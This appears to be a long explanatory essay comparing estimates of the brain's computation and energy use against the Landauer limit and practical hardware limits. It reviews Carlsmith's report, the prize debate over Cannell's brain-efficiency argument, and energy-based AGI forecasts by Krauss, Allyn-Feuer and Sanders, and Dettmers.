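The brain processes that neuroscientists have measured release far more energy than kT, which is 4.3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. Open Philanthropy puts the energy of a typical cortical spike at 10^10 to 10^11 kT. Lennie's numbers give 1.1 × 10^-10 joules per spike, or 2.6 × 10^10 kT, including the spike's effects at the synapses. Divided among 17,500 synapses, that is about 1.5 million kT per arriving signal. Carlsmith also cites a 1998 estimate by Simon Laughlin and colleagues that cells and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 kT per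 bit, though he isn't sure exactly what they counted as a bit.

A molecule of ATP releases about 25 kT of energy, or 15 kT if it yields 0.4 electronvolts. At 25 kT each, 20 watts could supply at most 2 × 10^20 ATP per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP to match one FLOP of computing, which would put its total below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The brain can use energy in slightly smaller amounts than one ATP, because each of the three sodium ions that an ATP pumps out of a cell can do work as it flows back in. But even a single ion releases several times the Landauer limit.

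There are general reasons to expect so much waste. Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that a system which makes its signals large to overcome noise can't be thermodynamically reversible, and he thinks nearly everything in the brain works this way. Neurotransmitters drift across the synapse by diffusion, which always increases entropy. Michael Frank draws a similar contrast with his own field, reversible computing, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020). Engineers of reversible hardware can use a signal's inertia to carry it while losing almost no energy, or send magnetic pulses through superconductors. Diffusion has no inertia to exploit, and Frank sees no evidence of anything like reversible computing in biology.

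Any exceptions are probably small and slow. Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that ribosomes, the machines that build a cell's proteins, come within about two orders of magnitude of the Landauer limit. He expects neurons to be much less efficient but says he doesn't know. Frank suggests that chemical reactions close to equilibrium, such as those that keep conditions inside a cell stable, might do something useful with less than a kT of energy per step. Some of the gradual changes involved in learning might also waste very little energy. No evidence supports or rules out such effects. Frank provisionally assumes that they would make only a small difference to the computing needed to simulate a brain.

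Kaplan finds it implausible that a great deal of computation is hidden inside neurons, because neurons don't differ much between species. If most of the human brain's computing happened inside its neurons, the neurons of very simple animals would probably do a great deal of computing too, and someone would have to explain when and why that ability evolved.

Carlsmith finds the hardware arguments more convincing than the algorithmic ones, but he notes that they barely use the Landauer limit. They convert heat directly into FLOPs without counting erased bits. An argument of this form gives no particular reason to use 0.69 kT as the energy per FLOP. Someone who accepts Christiano's figure of ten ATP per FLOP should use that instead, which gives a bound more than 300 times lower. If all the useful work happens in synaptic signals, at 6 × 10^-15 joules each, then 20 watts supports about 3 × 10^15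 signals per second, a calculation that uses Merkle's method.

### What the experts accepted

Riedel accepted the most of the argument. He was very convinced by the cap on erasures, and thought it very reasonable to conclude that 10^22 FLOP/s would be enough if a digital computer can simulate the brain's kind of computation without much overhead. He gave a small probability to that assumption being false, and would be fairly shocked if it were.

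Kaplan called the calculation a very reasonable loose upper bound, but said it was so loose that the Landauer limit hardly seemed relevant. He compared it to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. He still found it useful for answering people who say that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes, or that matching the brain would require simulating its biophysics in detail.

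Wolpert accepted the cap on erasures as a back-of-the-envelope figure that might appear in a popular science journal but not a physics journal. He thought that anyone who believes the brain needs far more than 10^22 FLOP/s has to address it. He did not endorse converting it into FLOPs, and warned that emulating the brain could add a lot of computation, because the brain's biochemistry directly carries out some operations that would be hard to simulate in silicon. Frank also accepted the cap and was reluctant to convert it into FLOP/s, partly because he isn't a neuroscientist.

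Wallace and the neuroscientist Stephen Larson doubted that the Landauer limit could provide a useful bound on FLOP/s. Larson thought some of the brain's computation might not erase bits. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the Open Philanthropy report, but he did not try to make them representative, and he says his way of finding them may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from a representative group of the same size.

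They also disagreed about how much the brain computes. Riedel and Kaplan both expected the true figure to be far below the bound, while the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thought nobody can yet limit how much biological detail might matter. Carlsmith himself thinks a requirement above 7 × 10^21 is very unlikely, but says this is not "a hard physical limit imposing a clean upper bound".

### The brain in FLOP/s

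Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the brain's signals closely enough to reproduce its abilities. He starts with 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic signals per second. The simplest models need about one FLOP per signal to work out its effect on the receiving neuron. Allowing up to 100 FLOPs per signal covers more complicated synapses and several theories of learning, and gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

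A simulation of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. A simplified model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes about 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the ion currents through the membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 for the whole brain. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

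The top of this range is about 70,000 times lower than the 7 × 10^21 from the limit method, and the bottom is almost nine orders of magnitude lower. For anyone who accepts the mechanistic range, the limit method adds very little. It matters mainly as a check on higher estimates:

- Updating every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a signal arrives, would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.
- In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the behaviour of a single, very detailed model neuron. The network needed about 10^10 FLOP/s, which would be 10^21 for the whole brain.
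- Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that emulating the brain would take 10^22 FLOP/s at the level of its electrophysiology and 10^25 at the level of its metabolism.
- Henry Markram, who led a project to simulate the brain, put a simulation of every molecule at 4 × 10^29.

Sandberg and Bostrom's two figures and Markram's exceed the limit method's bound. This doesn't contradict any law of physics, because simulating a physical system, such as a glass of water, can take more computation than the system itself performs. But if the hardware arguments are right, most of the detail in such brain simulations is unnecessary for matching the brain's abilities.

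Counting a system's small parts can easily overestimate its computation. Carlsmith tried the mechanistic method on a chip, Nvidia's V100, as if he did not know how it worked. The chip has 2 × 10^10 transistors and its clock ticks about 10^9 times per second, so counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs 10^14 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times less. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computation in the same way if groups of neurons work together to represent a few variables. Recordings suggest they might, since about ten numbers can often summarise the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons.

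The report also includes functional estimates, which scale up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. For vision, Carlsmith used an image classifier that needs 10^9 FLOPs per picture, ran it at ten pictures a second, and guessed how much of the visual cortex it could replace and how much larger it would have to be to match human vision. He calls these guesses very made-up. Finally, he considered estimates based on communication, in which AI Impacts found that top supercomputers have around 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each connection their signals can cross per second, and applied that ratio to the brain.

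| Estimate | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic, 1 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic signal | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, from Moravec's figures for detecting edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, from neural networks that predict its spikes | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex, from an image classifier | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Communication, from supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit method, 512 erasures per 8-bit multiplication | 10^19 |
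| One ATP per FLOP | 10^20 |
| Limit method, one erasure per FLOP | 7 × 10^21 |

The two retina estimates show that the estimated amount of computation depends heavily on how the task is defined. Networks that predict exactly when each cell in the retina will fire need at least 10,000 times as much computation as Moravec allowed for finding edges and motion.

Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. He also estimated the minimum FLOP/s needed to run a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, putting 15% on less than 10^13, 30% on 10^13 to 10^15, 30% on 10^15 to 10^17, 20% on 10^17 to 10^21, and 5% on more than 10^21.

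### Seven times the limit, or 70 billion

People also use the Landauer limit to judge how efficient the brain is, and the results depend even more on what counts as an operation. Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* compares the brain with the limit in two ways, and the results differ by ten orders of magnitude. The paper takes the limit at body temperature to be 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, less than half the true value of 2.97 × 10^-21, so the figures below are corrected from Sandberg's.

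Sandberg divided the brain's maximum rate of bit erasure among its synapses. With 10^11 neurons and 8,000 synapses per neuron, each synapse could erase 8.4 million bits per second (Sandberg's figure was 20 million). He then estimated the computing needed to simulate a synapse with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which takes 1,200 FLOPs per simulated millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s in real time. A synapse's share of the brain's power therefore allows only seven erasures per FLOP (Sandberg's figure was 16.6). An ordinary 8-bit operation erases at least eight bits, so a conventional computer could not run this simulation on 20 watts at body temperature, even with perfect hardware. Sandberg concluded that synapses are fairly efficient computers.

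The result depends almost entirely on the choice of model. As Sandberg notes, Izhikevich's model takes only 13 FLOPs per millisecond, which allows about 650 erasures per FLOP. Using one Hodgkin–Huxley model per neuron, instead of one per synapse, allows 56,000 erasures per FLOP. More importantly, a membrane does not solve the equations that describe it. If those equations counted as computation by the membrane, the glass of water would be an infinitely efficient computer.

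In his other calculation, Sandberg estimated how much information the brain's activity actually loses. Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf had studied a network of simple model neurons whose activity is chaotic, so two nearly identical starting states soon lead to very different patterns of spikes. Each time the range of possible states doubles, an observer loses one bit of knowledge about the network. Monteforte and Wolf found a loss of roughly one bit per neuron per spike.

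Strictly, this measures how fast the network's future becomes unpredictable, while the Landauer limit concerns information about its past. But a network can hold only a limited amount of information, so new bits must displace old ones at about the same rate. At one spike per second, 10^11 neurons would lose 10^11 bits per second. Losing them takes at least 3 × 10^-10 watts, and the brain uses 70 billion times as much. This treats each spike as one irreversible yes-or-no decision, which Sandberg considers not too unreasonable.

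A more recent calculation puts the brain close to the Landauer limit. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, modelled the brain as many small spheres of neurons that store information in repeating patterns of spikes. They estimated that it performs up to 6.24 × 10^18 double-precision (64-bit) operations per second. They assumed that each operation erases both of its inputs, or 128 bits, so the Landauer limit gives a minimum power of 2.37 watts. By their figure, the brain uses 3 watts for computing and communication, which is 1.26 times that minimum. The brain's full 20 watts would be 8.4 times the minimum.

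| Operation counted | Operations per second | Bits erased by each | Minimum power (watts) | 20 watts as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 10^11 | 1 | 3 × 10^-10 | 7 × 10^10 |
| Synaptic signal | 3 × 10^14 | 1 | 9 × 10^-7 | 2 × 10^7 |
| Double-precision operation (Ma and Guo) | 6.24 × 10^18 | 128 | 2.37 | 8.4 |
| FLOP in a Hodgkin–Huxley model of each synapse | 10^21 | 1 | 2.9 | 7 |

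The speed that Ma and Guo assume is more than 60 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. If the cortex sends 7 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 synaptic signals per second, each signal would have to be equivalent to at least 20,000 double-precision operations. Ma and Guo get this speed by estimating that the brain can store 7.48 × 10^18 bytes and assuming that it processes all of them about 20 times per second. Their more conservative storage estimate is 900 times smaller. Using that estimate in the same formula would put the brain at about 1,150 times the limit.

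They also estimated the brain's speed from spikes, counting one operation for nearly every synapse on a neuron each time it fires. This gave 1.72 × 10^18 operations per second, or 20 million per neuron. A neuron with 10,000 synapses would have to fire 2,000 times per second to reach that, but the average cortical neuron fires about once a second or less.

Ma and Guo treat their result's closeness to the Landauer limit as support for their model of the brain. But the limit can only rule out estimates that are too high. Any lower estimate, including one bit per spike, would also have been consistent with it.

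## Whether the brain is already close to the best that physics allows

Sandberg's multiples of 7 and 70 billion compare the brain with a machine that erases every bit at the Landauer limit, which no working computer does. In a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell instead compared the brain with the best machine that engineers could realistically build with the same power budget. He concluded that the brain's energy efficiency is within about an order of magnitude of that machine's, and that AI that matches the brain would therefore have little room left to improve through better hardware.

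Cannell was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who holds that evolution left the brain grossly inefficient. If the brain were a million times less efficient than it could be, hardware could still improve a millionfold after machines reached human level. Cannell estimated that this would take two decades at the usual rate of progress, or much less if the machines did the engineering themselves. Writers on AI call a rapid rise from human level to far beyond it a fast takeoff. If the brain is already near the practical limit, hardware will have made most of its possible improvement by the time machines match the brain, and the takeoff should be slower.

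The essay received little technical scrutiny until Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, offered money to anyone who seriously examined its physics. The post drew more than a hundred comments, including many replies from Cannell.

### Cannell's argument

Cannell starts from the claim that a fast, reliable and irreversible switch needs far more energy than the Landauer limit. He assumes about 1 electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, which is 56 times the limit at room temperature. (By his own formula for errors, e^(−E/kT), such a switch fails once in 6 × 10^16 operations. He says once in 10^25, which would take 1.5 electronvolts, but the difference hardly affects his argument.)

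Cannell then applies the same reasoning to wires. He pictures a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Each tile copies a bit from its neighbour and erases the one it held before. At roughly 1 electronvolt per tile, moving a bit one millimetre takes about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). He allows 10 femtojoules for a low-voltage wire with elaborate error correction. The brain has about a billion metres of axons and dendrites. If each carries 10 bits per second, the 100-femtojoule figure gives a minimum of 1 watt for moving signals.

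Moving signals takes much more energy in a chip, because its memory is separate from its arithmetic units. An artificial neural network consists mostly of weights, stored numbers that set the strength of each connection. At Cannell's rate, fetching an 8-bit weight from a centimetre away takes 8 × 10^-12 joules. Fetching 10^14 of them per second would take 800 watts before the chip did any arithmetic. Chips reduce this energy use by applying each fetched weight to many calculations at once. The brain avoids it because each synapse stores the strength of its own connection.

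Finally, Cannell argues that a synapse does a fair amount of computation each time a signal arrives. It in effect reads a stored weight, multiplies the signal by it, and may adjust the weight. It does this with charged particles, whose number varies randomly by roughly its square root, so a precision of b bits requires about 2^(2b) particles, or 65,536 for 8 bits. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one multiplication takes about 10^-15 joules, so 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second take 0.1 to 1 watt.

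By this estimate, wires and synapses together need at least 1 to 2 watts, and the brain uses 10 to 20. Cannell concludes that the brain is close to the best practical computer for about 10 watts, meaning that a designer could not greatly improve its speed, size or energy use without worsening another of the three.

### How precise is a synapse?

One commenter in the prize discussion found the conclusion implausible. To pass on one spike, a synapse releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules, thousands of ions cross the membrane, and the cell then has to pump everything back. Because all these steps are irreversible, the commenter could not see how the process came within even a factor of 1,000 of the limit.

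Cannell replied that a synapse needs many particles to average out the noise, because it works with continuous quantities. He also said that a digital circuit for the same job would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors. The commenter answered that this did not explain why the ten-thousandfold redundancy was necessary.

Whether the brain is close to the physical limit depends on how precise its synapses are. Lennie's figures gave about 6 × 10^-15 joules for each signal that arrives at a synapse, which is six times Cannell's minimum for 8 bits. But Cannell also cites measurements that suggest an average precision of about 5 bits. That precision requires only 1,024 particles, or 1.6 × 10^-17 joules, so the synapse would use nearly 400 times the minimum. Cannell argues that a minority of large, precise synapses dominates the average because the required energy quadruples with each extra bit. He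 chose 8 bits partly because AI researchers have found that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well.

Both figures concern the stored strength of a connection. A single transmission is much less precise, because only about 20% of arriving signals release any transmitter. Averaging out that randomness to 8-bit precision (one part in 256) would take about 260,000 signals, or three days at one signal per second. A neuron can average over its thousands of synapses instead, but then no single synapse is doing an 8-bit multiplication, and Cannell's minimum for each signal is too high.

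In the same discussion, a commenter, Max H, objected to treating synaptic signals as arithmetic. A chip rated at a million FLOP/s can multiply any million pairs of numbers each second, but nobody can choose two numbers for a synapse to multiply. Max H argued that the amount of computation needed to simulate synapses does not show how much they compute, just as it would not for a glass of water. Max H also expected that one could remove many neurons from a brain with little effect on what it computes, as engineers already do with artificial networks.

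Cannell answered that the same is true of a student's first neural network, which may waste most of the capacity of the chip it runs on, but people still rate the chip by its FLOP/s. He said that how well the brain uses its synapses is a question about software. This is a fair defence of a claim about hardware, but it means that a machine might match human abilities with far fewer operations than the brain uses, even if synapses are as efficient as he thinks.

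### Switches and wires

Cannell maintained that kT ln 2 applies only to erasures that are extremely slow or no more reliable than a coin toss. DaemonicSigil, another participant, disagreed, calculating that reliable erasure needs only around kT. But Cannell had limited his claim to conventional hardware, for which his figure of about 50 kT is reasonable.

Cannell's model of wires held up less well. The physicist Steven Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, points out that physics sets essentially no minimum energy for moving a bit. For example, the Earth carries all the data stored on it around the Sun every year while losing almost no energy.

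Byrnes attributes the energy lost in chips to their voltages. Wires, like gates and axons, have capacitance, so they lose energy in proportion to the square of the voltage when they switch. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, because heat gives some electrons extra energy and too many of them would cross a lower barrier. A signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Engineers use the higher voltage for both transistors and wires because that is far simpler, so the wires lose about 500,000 times more energy than they need to.

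Cannell had argued that real chips support his model because they lose about as much energy as it predicts. But Byrnes's formula gives about 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre at today's voltages, nearly the same as Cannell's lower figure, so we can't tell from ordinary chips which of them is right.

A long coaxial cable can use less energy per bit per millimetre than Cannell's limit allows. Ege Erdil suggested looking for a cable that broke the limit, although he doubted that an Ethernet cable would. A commenter called spxtr then did the calculation for a thick coaxial cable, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) quotes it. Over 100 metres, the cable turns about nine-tenths of a 1-watt signal into heat. The remaining signal is still billions of times stronger than the thermal noise, so by the standard formula for a noisy channel the cable can carry about 160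 billion bits per second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure.

Another commenter traced the tile model to a 2012 paper by Ralph Cavin and colleagues on the limits of chips. Cavin's group used it for switches packed as densely as possible, where each output has to be copied to about four new inputs. For long wires, they used the same kind of capacitance formula as Byrnes.

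Cannell replied that he regretted calling his limit "fundamental". He meant a trade-off between energy, size and speed at the scale of nanometres. A thick cable saves energy by sending each bit as an electromagnetic wave, but it takes up far more room than a wire on a chip. He also cited Merkle's figure of 5 femtojoules per millimetre for a myelinated axon, which is close to that of copper wires on chips. He thought it unlikely to be a coincidence that evolution and engineering had reached about the same efficiency with different materials.

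The narrower claim is plausible, since a brain has to fit a billion metres of wiring into little more than a litre. But it describes the trade-offs of known designs, and engineers may find better ones. Byrnes lists several that could work in principle, such as a tiny voltage converter at every transistor or a mechanical switch that responds to a millivolt. Some exist as laboratory prototypes. He does not expect chipmakers to adopt any of them soon, so he and Cannell largely agree on the practical outlook for wires.

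### Cooling

Cannell also argued that heat stops the brain from being much smaller. If the brain kept the same parts in the same arrangement but its radius shrank tenfold, the wires would be ten times shorter and give off a tenth of the heat, while the synapses would give off as much as before. The surface would be a hundred times smaller, so each square centimetre would have to shed ten times as much heat from the wires and a hundred times as much from the synapses.

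To show how severe this is, he calculated how hot a shrunken brain would get if it could lose heat only by radiation. A commenter objected that brains and chips don't cool that way. Blood carries heat out of the brain, and metal and air or liquid carry it away from a chip. The brain is at most about 2.5 °C warmer than its blood, while cooling with liquid nitrogen would provide a temperature difference almost a hundred times larger.

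Cannell said he had meant the radiation figures only as a starting point, for a device without any cooling. He agreed that engineers can cool a computer far more aggressively, but this takes energy, and an animal with a 20-watt brain has little to spare. Cooling may well explain why the brain isn't smaller, but it is a much weaker constraint on a machine that can have pumps and a large radiator.

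### How the prize was judged

Gietelink Oldenziel awarded prizes of $150 each to Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes. Cannell put up part of the money. The prizes were for new and substantive technical arguments, whether or not they were right. General arguments about takeoff did not count.

Gietelink Oldenziel, who judged the contest as a layman, had been sympathetic to Cannell's views and had given a talk on them, but was much more sceptical after the contest. The tile model now seemed "likely invalid", though many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers still seemed sensible. The cable calculation is better evidence against the model than this change of mind, because anyone can check it.

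### Limits on neurons

The brain could be close to the best that evolution can make out of neurons even if much better machines are possible. The evidence for this comes from biology and does not depend on Cannell's model. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the journalist Douglas Fox describes several physical limits on brains built from neurons.

One is noise in thin axons. The channels that open to produce a spike are proteins so small that random thermal motion can open or close them. Stiffer channels would be steadier but would take more energy to operate. Neurons instead rely on many channels acting together, and a thinner axon has room for fewer. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres in diameter, a single channel that opens by accident can set off a spike.

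According to Fox, the brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six accidental spikes per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Six per second can't be typical of the cortex, where neurons average about one spike per second or less. But Lennie puts the average cortical axon's width at 300 nanometres, so evolution could at most halve it before accidental spikes overwhelmed the signal.

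Wiring is another limit. Signals have further to travel in a larger brain, and thicker axons only partly offset the delay. Doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but makes its signals only about 40% faster. As brains grow from species to species, the volume of wiring also increases faster than the volume of grey matter. Large brains reduce these problems by dividing into specialised areas with few long connections between them. These connections seem to matter a great deal, since studies have found that people with more direct links between brain areas tend to have higher IQs and better working memory.

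Primates have an advantage because most of their cortical neurons stay small as the brain grows. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human one, built to the usual rodent proportions, would weigh 45 kilograms. Even so, the human brain uses a fifth of the body's energy, compared with about 9% in other great apes. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could meet this demand only because they learned to cook, which let them get more calories from their food.

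Laughlin doubts that these constraints set a hard limit on brain function, and expects diminishing returns instead. Some of them also come from the rest of the animal rather than from its neurons. Byrnes imagined brains grown in vats, with machines to feed them and cool them with water at 1 °C. They could be much larger than any brain that has to fit inside a skull and live on the food its owner can find. Cannell objected that they would take too long to train. They would also still have slow axons and long wires.

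A commenter who worked for Cannell agreed with him that the brain is very energy-efficient, but noted that signals travel at roughly 0.5 to 10 metres per second along axons and about 250 million metres per second along metal wires. A digital mind could also add new long-distance connections, which an adult brain cannot. The commenter therefore rejected Cannell's conclusion and thought that AI could rapidly improve itself by changing its software.

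### Machines with more than 20 watts

Cannell attributes the brain's slowness to its small power supply. With a fixed amount of power, a network can be small and fast or large and slow, and the large one can store far more of what it learns. He estimates that a machine with the brain's efficiency and number of connections would need 10 watts to run at a thousand steps per second and 10 megawatts to run at a billion.

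No animal could supply 10 megawatts, but the largest AI data centres draw more than 100. By Cannell's figures, such a site could power ten of these machines, each working a million times faster than the 10-watt version. Nobody could cool one in the space of a skull, and spreading it out would lengthen its wires and slow it down. Still, even if a design is nearly ideal at 20 watts, that is little evidence of what a machine could do with megawatts of power.

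Several critics accepted Cannell's physics, or thought it not worth disputing, and still rejected his conclusion about takeoff. Byrnes imagined an AI that matches a human brain but uses 1,000 times as much power. That is 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, so the machine could use about 3,600 times the brain's power before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker. Byrnes added that the world would run out of AI chips long before it ran out of electricity to run them.

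Cannell largely agreed, and said that chip production was by far the tightest constraint at the time. But he thought energy would matter later. He wrote that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of power, enough to run only 250 million machines of 20 kilowatts each.

This puts a very high limit on how many machines could run. By comparison, the United States has about 170 million workers, who don't work around the clock. A takeoff also wouldn't need the whole world's power. The 950 terawatt-hours that the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030 would run 5.4 million such machines all year. The total also depends heavily on the assumption that each machine draws 20 kilowatts. In his 2022 essay, Cannell had estimated that 1,000 chips drawing a megawatt could run 1,000 brain-sized networks, or 1 kilowatt each. At that rate, 5 terawatts would run 5 billion.

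Other commenters doubted that total computing power was the right thing to compare, since the Spanish conquistadors had far less combined brainpower than the peoples they conquered. Another asked whether millions of human-level AIs that think 1,000 times faster than people would be "insanely transformative", and Cannell replied that they would.

The dispute about takeoff is therefore mostly about software. Cannell argued that evolution had refined the brain's way of learning over the same period as its hardware, so large improvements to the way it learns are also unlikely. A critic pointed out that Einstein's brain did not use twice the power of anyone else's, which suggests that the same hardware can produce very different results.

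Cannell limits his claim to abilities that mattered during evolution, such as vision, and accepts that the brain is inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers. The brain of someone who takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers uses about 1,200 joules in that time. The supercomputer Frontier uses about 1.2 × 10^-11 joules for the same multiplication, a hundred trillion times less.

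## Forecasts built on energy limits

In 2015 the website Edge asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. The theoretical physicist Lawrence Krauss (2015) replied in *What, Me Worry?* that he looked forward to them but did not expect them to rival human minds soon. Like Merkle, he based his argument on energy, but Merkle had used the energy of nerve impulses to argue that engineers would soon overtake the brain.

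He wrote that a machine with the mind's storage and processing power, built with the computers of the time, would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity used. The brain needs about 10 watts, a trillion times less. A trillion is about 2^40, and the efficiency of computers was doubling roughly every three years, so machines would need 40 doublings, or 120 years, to match the brain's efficiency.

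### The operation count behind Krauss's 120 years

The answer depends on how many operations per second the mind performs. Krauss gave no figure, so Sandberg inferred one in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. He had estimated that the world's computers used about 25 nanojoules (2.5 × 10^-8 joules) per operation on average. At that rate, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10^20 operations per second. With the more efficient graphics chips (GPUs) of the time, it would power 10^22 operations per second.

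The lower figure is 400,000 times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith later thought was probably enough. Sandberg knew of only one published estimate in the same range, by the philosopher Paul Thagard, who suggested that even individual protein molecules might do some of the brain's computing. Sandberg also pointed out that GPUs could already transcribe speech fairly well. If the brain performed 10^22 operations per second, a GPU performing 10^11 would have a hundred-billionth of its power. Understanding speech uses only a small part of the brain, but surely more than a hundred-billionth of it.

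Sandberg also revised the doubling time to 1.57 years, which would shorten the wait to 63 years. But Krauss's doubling time was closer to the rate since 2000. According to Ho and colleagues, efficiency doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 but only every 2.7 years after that.

The operation count matters far more. If matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, a machine that performs 10^13 FLOP/J, a reasonable figure for recent AI chips at low precision, needs 100 watts. At the H100's 16-bit efficiency it needs about 700 watts, the power draw of one H100. According to Epoch AI, GPUs account for only about 40% of the power used in AI data centres, so the 100 watts becomes 250 when cooling, networking and other equipment are included. Even with Krauss's implied 4 × 10^20 operations per second, chips running at 10^13 FLOP/J would need 40 megawatts rather than 10 terawatts.

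By 2017, two years after Krauss wrote, Nvidia was selling the DGX-1, a cabinet of eight V100 chips that reached 10^15 FLOP/s on 3.5 kilowatts. The machine could not think like a person, but this was not because it lacked electrical power.

Krauss did not mention that, by his numbers, an operation would use 2.5 × 10^-20 joules after 40 doublings, about nine times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. An 8-bit multiplication has to erase at least eight bits, so a conventional chip would need almost perfect hardware to use so little energy. If the mind did perform 4 × 10^20 operations per second, ordinary chips would probably never match it on 10 watts. Krauss did say that 40 doublings were extremely unlikely unless computers changed fundamentally.

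A machine could compete with the brain without matching its power consumption or doing tasks the same way. Sandberg gave the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which might take a person an hour. A computer does it almost instantly because it represents the list compactly, while a person has to handle each item through slow, general-purpose conscious thought. He concluded that the brain proves only that a system this efficient can exist. Other systems might do the same mental work with far less computation, so showing that AI is distant would require a tighter constraint than an energy estimate.

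### A gigawatt for each machine

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made a more detailed forecast in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest. They multiplied the probabilities of ten events and got 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, had studied possible successors to the transistor for his doctorate. By "transformative AGI" (artificial general intelligence) they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than a person would cost. The ten events include inventing the right algorithms, building cheap robots and avoiding a major war. The least likely, at 16%, is that running a machine equivalent to one person will cost less than $25 an hour.

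That step depends on their estimate of the brain's computation. They started from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, multiplied by about 1,000 because real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones, then by 100 because a neuron can decide whether to fire about 100 times a second. The result was 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Running a machine at the upper figure would take a million H100s. They allowed 1.4 kilowatts for each, including cooling and other equipment, so the machine would draw over a gigawatt. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $100,000 an hour, but it would have to cost around $10 an hour to undercut a well-paid office worker.

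Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered four ways to close this gap:

- Cheaper energy: even if fusion power were almost free, 100 million of these machines would use 10^17 watts, about as much as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.
- Less energy per transistor: at room temperature, lowering the voltage that controls a transistor by 60 millivolts reduces the current through it tenfold at most. The figure is (kT/e) ln 10, where e is the charge of an electron, so it comes from the thermal motion of electrons and not from any flaw in manufacturing. A switch has to pass far more current when it is on than when it is off, so its voltage cannot fall very far.
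- Fewer transistors per operation: recent trends in chip design would give about a sevenfold improvement in 15 years, and they could imagine a hundredfold at best.
- Fewer operations: a machine might do a person's work with far less computation than they attributed to the brain.

They gave the first two less than a 1% chance of closing the gap. They were at least 99% sure that if AI did reach human cost by 2043, it would do so by needing far less computation than the brain. They had no idea how much it would need, so they spread their probability evenly over ten orders of magnitude.

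The 16% therefore comes mainly from uncertainty about software. Their physics is sound, but it applies to a machine that performs 10^21 FLOP/s. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, one H100 is sufficient. By their figures, it would cost $2.50 an hour to rent, including about 10 cents for electricity, so the cost step would already have been met in 2023. However, the energy argument isn't essential to their conclusion. Even if the cost step were certain, the other nine probabilities would multiply to only 2.5%.

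Their estimate of the brain is also hard to reconcile with the Landauer limit. A brain that performed 10^21 FLOP/s on 20 watts would use 2 × 10^-20 joules per FLOP, enough to erase fewer than seven bits. It would be more efficient than even a perfect conventional 8-bit chip. The arguments about heat in neurons make this implausible, unless most of those FLOPs describe a simulation of neurons rather than the useful work neurons do.

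### Dettmers on memory and the end of better chips

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is known for methods that let AI models run on low-precision numbers. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) complains that people who write about superintelligence treat computation as abstract when it is physical. He gives several arguments, only one of them directly about energy.

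That argument is about brains. Dettmers says that the calories a primate can obtain limit how many neurons it can have, and that humans have reached the maximum. A pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and he thinks her gut could not supply enough energy if both were larger. He also says that digital computers are close to "the same limits", but he doesn't calculate an energy limit for them. The dietary limit doesn't apply to a data centre, whose operator can buy more power.

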